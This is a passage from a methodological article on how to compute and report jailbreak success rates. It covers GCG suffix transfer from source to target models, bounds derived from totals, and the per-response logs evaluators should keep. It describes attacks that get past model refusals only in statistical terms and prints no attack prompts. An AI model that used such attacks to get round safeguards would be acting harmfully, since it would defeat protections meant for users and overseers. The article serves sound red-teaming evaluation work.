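Subtracting the plain-request rates gives net gains of 84.8 points on GPT-3.5, 38.9 on GPT-4 and 47.9 on Claude-1. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for these models, so repeating a plain request would probably have added little to those rates. At a normal temperature, repetition might have added a lot, as Luo and Han's 56 percent on GPT-3.5 suggests, though they used a different list and judge. For PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and counted any success, so its 66.0 percent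 could reflect up to 32 responses per behavior.

The original paper also reports inconsistent figures. Its overview of results gives 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models. These figures also match whole numbers out of 388, so they may come from other runs. Anyone citing the paper should name the table row.

An accurate version of the repeated claim is that at least one of up to four GCG prompts per behavior worked on 86.6 percent of 388 behaviors on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 47.9 percent on Claude-1, compared with 1.8, 8.0 and 0 percent for plain requests. It would help to add that "Claude-1" in this table means Claude Instant 1. The missing details don't undermine the draft-model paper's own results, because those come from its own measurements of transfer to small models.

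### Recovering rates from totals

Many papers report only each model's overall success rate. In the invented table, those totals would be 60 of 100 attack prompts succeeding on the source and 36 on the target. Calculating the source-conditioned rate also requires the number of prompts that worked on both models, and the totals give only a range for that number.

Call that number x. It can't exceed 36, because only 36 prompts worked on the target. It could be as low as zero, because 40 prompts failed on the source and all 36 target successes could be among them. The source-conditioned rate, x/60, therefore lies between 0 and 36/60, or 60 percent. In general, if s and t are the success rates on the source and the target,

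max(0, s + t − 1) / s ≤ P(T | S) ≤ min(s, t) / s.

The same reasoning gives a range for the refusal-only rate, the attack's success rate on behaviors whose plain request the target refused. The target answered 20 plain requests and 36 attack prompts. Between 0 and 20 behaviors could be counted in both figures, so the attack worked on between 16 and 36 of the 80 refused behaviors, a rate of 20 to 45 percent.

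| Rate | Range from totals | True value | Range if the outcomes tend to go together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-conditioned | 0–60% | 50% | 36–60% |
| Refusal-only | 20–45% | 25% | 20–36% |

Both true values lie toward the high-overlap end of their ranges, because behaviors that are easy in one run tend to be easy in the other. The last column assumes that success in one run never makes success in the other less likely. Under this assumption, the source-conditioned rate can't be below the target's overall 36 percent, and the refusal-only rate can't be above it. The assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail when the source can't understand the attack prompt, as probably happened with FlipAttack on Llama 3.1 8B.

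The totals are enough to calculate the raw rate, the net gain, the rescaled gain and the ratio exactly, but not the paired standard error of the net gain. With only the totals, that error could be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.3 points here. Calculated from the per-behavior records, it is 4.6 points.

Totals give a narrow range for a rate when its denominator includes almost every behavior. If the source rate were 98 percent, as in a separate experiment by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4's 46.9 percent would imply a source-conditioned rate between about 46 and 48 percent. If a target answers 1 percent of plain requests and 36 percent of attack prompts, the refusal-only rate must be between 35.4 and 36.4 percent. Current flagship models refuse almost every plain request on some lists, so the two totals nearly determine the refusal-only rate on those lists.

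If the attack rarely works on the source, the overall success rates can leave the source-conditioned rate almost unknown. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG worked 9 percent of the time on Llama 2, the source, and 17 percent of the time on GPT-4. It concludes that the suffixes exploit weaknesses that different models share. If both rates cover the same prompts, the source-conditioned rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It would be 100 percent if every prompt that worked on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4. It would be 0 percent if none did, and then the results would be no evidence of a shared weakness. Some of the 17 percent may also be requests that GPT-4 would have answered without a suffix.

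These ranges hold only if both totals cover the same prompts, with one response to each. They also leave out sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Matching the question to the denominator

An evaluator with the full records can choose the rate that answers their question. Every row of this table except the last uses the running example with one attack prompt per behavior.

| Question | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
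|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the attack work if the attacker sends every prompt? | Attack prompts that worked on the target | All attack prompts | 36/100 |
| How often does it work if the attacker tests prompts on the source first? | Prompts that worked on both models | Prompts that worked on the source | 30/60 |
| How often does one prompt get past both models? | Prompts that worked on both models | All attack prompts | 30/100 |
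| How strong is the attack on the target relative to the source? | Prompts that worked on the target | Prompts that worked on the source | 36/60 |
| How much does the attack add to asking plainly? | Attack prompts answered minus plain requests answered | All behaviors | 16/100 |
| How often does the attack overcome a refusal? | Refused behaviors on which the attack worked | Behaviors whose plain request the target refused | 20/80 |
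| How often do prompts that failed on the source work on the target? | Target successes among those prompts | Prompts that failed on the source | 6/40 |
| How often does a source success repeat? | Successes on a fresh try on the source | Prompts that worked on the source | 48/60 |
| On how many behaviors can an attacker with several prompts succeed? | Behaviors with at least one target success | All behaviors on the list | 2/10 |

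The last row uses behaviors A to E and the five others for which no prompt worked on the source. It counts only prompts that passed the source filter, so an attacker who also sent the prompts that failed it might do better.

An evaluator could report several of these rates for the running example in a few sentences: "We made one attack prompt for each of 100 behaviors and scored one response per prompt. The target answered 36 attack prompts and 20 plain requests, a net gain of 16 points (95 percent interval 7 to 25). Of the 60 prompts that worked on the source, 30 worked on the target and 48 worked again on the source. Of the 40 that failed on the source, 6 worked on the target."

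### A minimum record

All these rates can come from one file with a row for every response. Here are the rows for a single behavior.

| Behavior | Prompt | Model | Attempt | Judge label | Source outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Plain | Source | 1 | Refused | – |
| 17 | Plain | Target | 1 | Refused | – |
| 17 | Attack 17a | Source | 1 | Answered | Selecting try |
| 17 | Attack 17a | Source | 2 | Refused | Worked |
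| 17 | Attack 17a | Target | 1 | Answered | Worked |

The source outcome is the result of the attempt that the evaluator used to select prompts. The evaluator calculates the raw rate from the rows for attack prompts on the target, and the source-conditioned rate from only those rows whose source outcome is "worked". Matching each of these rows to the plain request for the same behavior gives the gains and losses. Later attempts on the source give the replay rate, and grouping rows by behavior gives the behavior-average and at-least-one rates. The running example needs only 500 rows.

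This file is hard to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterward without very detailed logs of the experiment. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't enough.

Nguyen and colleagues give a longer list of records to keep. For the models, it includes the exact version, system instructions, generation settings and random seeds. For the judge, it includes the version, instructions, original scores, success threshold and any outputs the scoring software couldn't interpret. They also recommend saving failed calls and retries. If 10 of the 100 attack prompts in the running example got no response because of a network error, dropping those prompts would raise the raw rate from 36 to 40 percent. They don't claim that all these records are available for their own study, which lacks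 a documented history of attempts for each request.

The file should also record the conditions of each run. In Uchibeke's study, no attack defeated more than five of the 14 models when the agent's rules forbade the payment. Under another set of instructions that told the agent to comply, 386 of 853 attacks defeated at least one model, and 13 attacks defeated thirteen models. Pooling the two sets of results would mix the effects of the attacks with those of the instructions.

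Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose estimands whose comparison would support their claim, and check that answering each request would really count as harmful. This information can't go in the rows. They also recommend reporting judge accuracy for each target and attack, which requires one more column for human labels on a random sample of responses.

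Researchers can publish the file without publishing working attacks by identifying each behavior and prompt only by number. Readers can then recalculate every rate, though they can't check the judge's labels. The MLCommons researchers withhold their attack prompts, templates and code from the public, but keep the underlying evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers to review.
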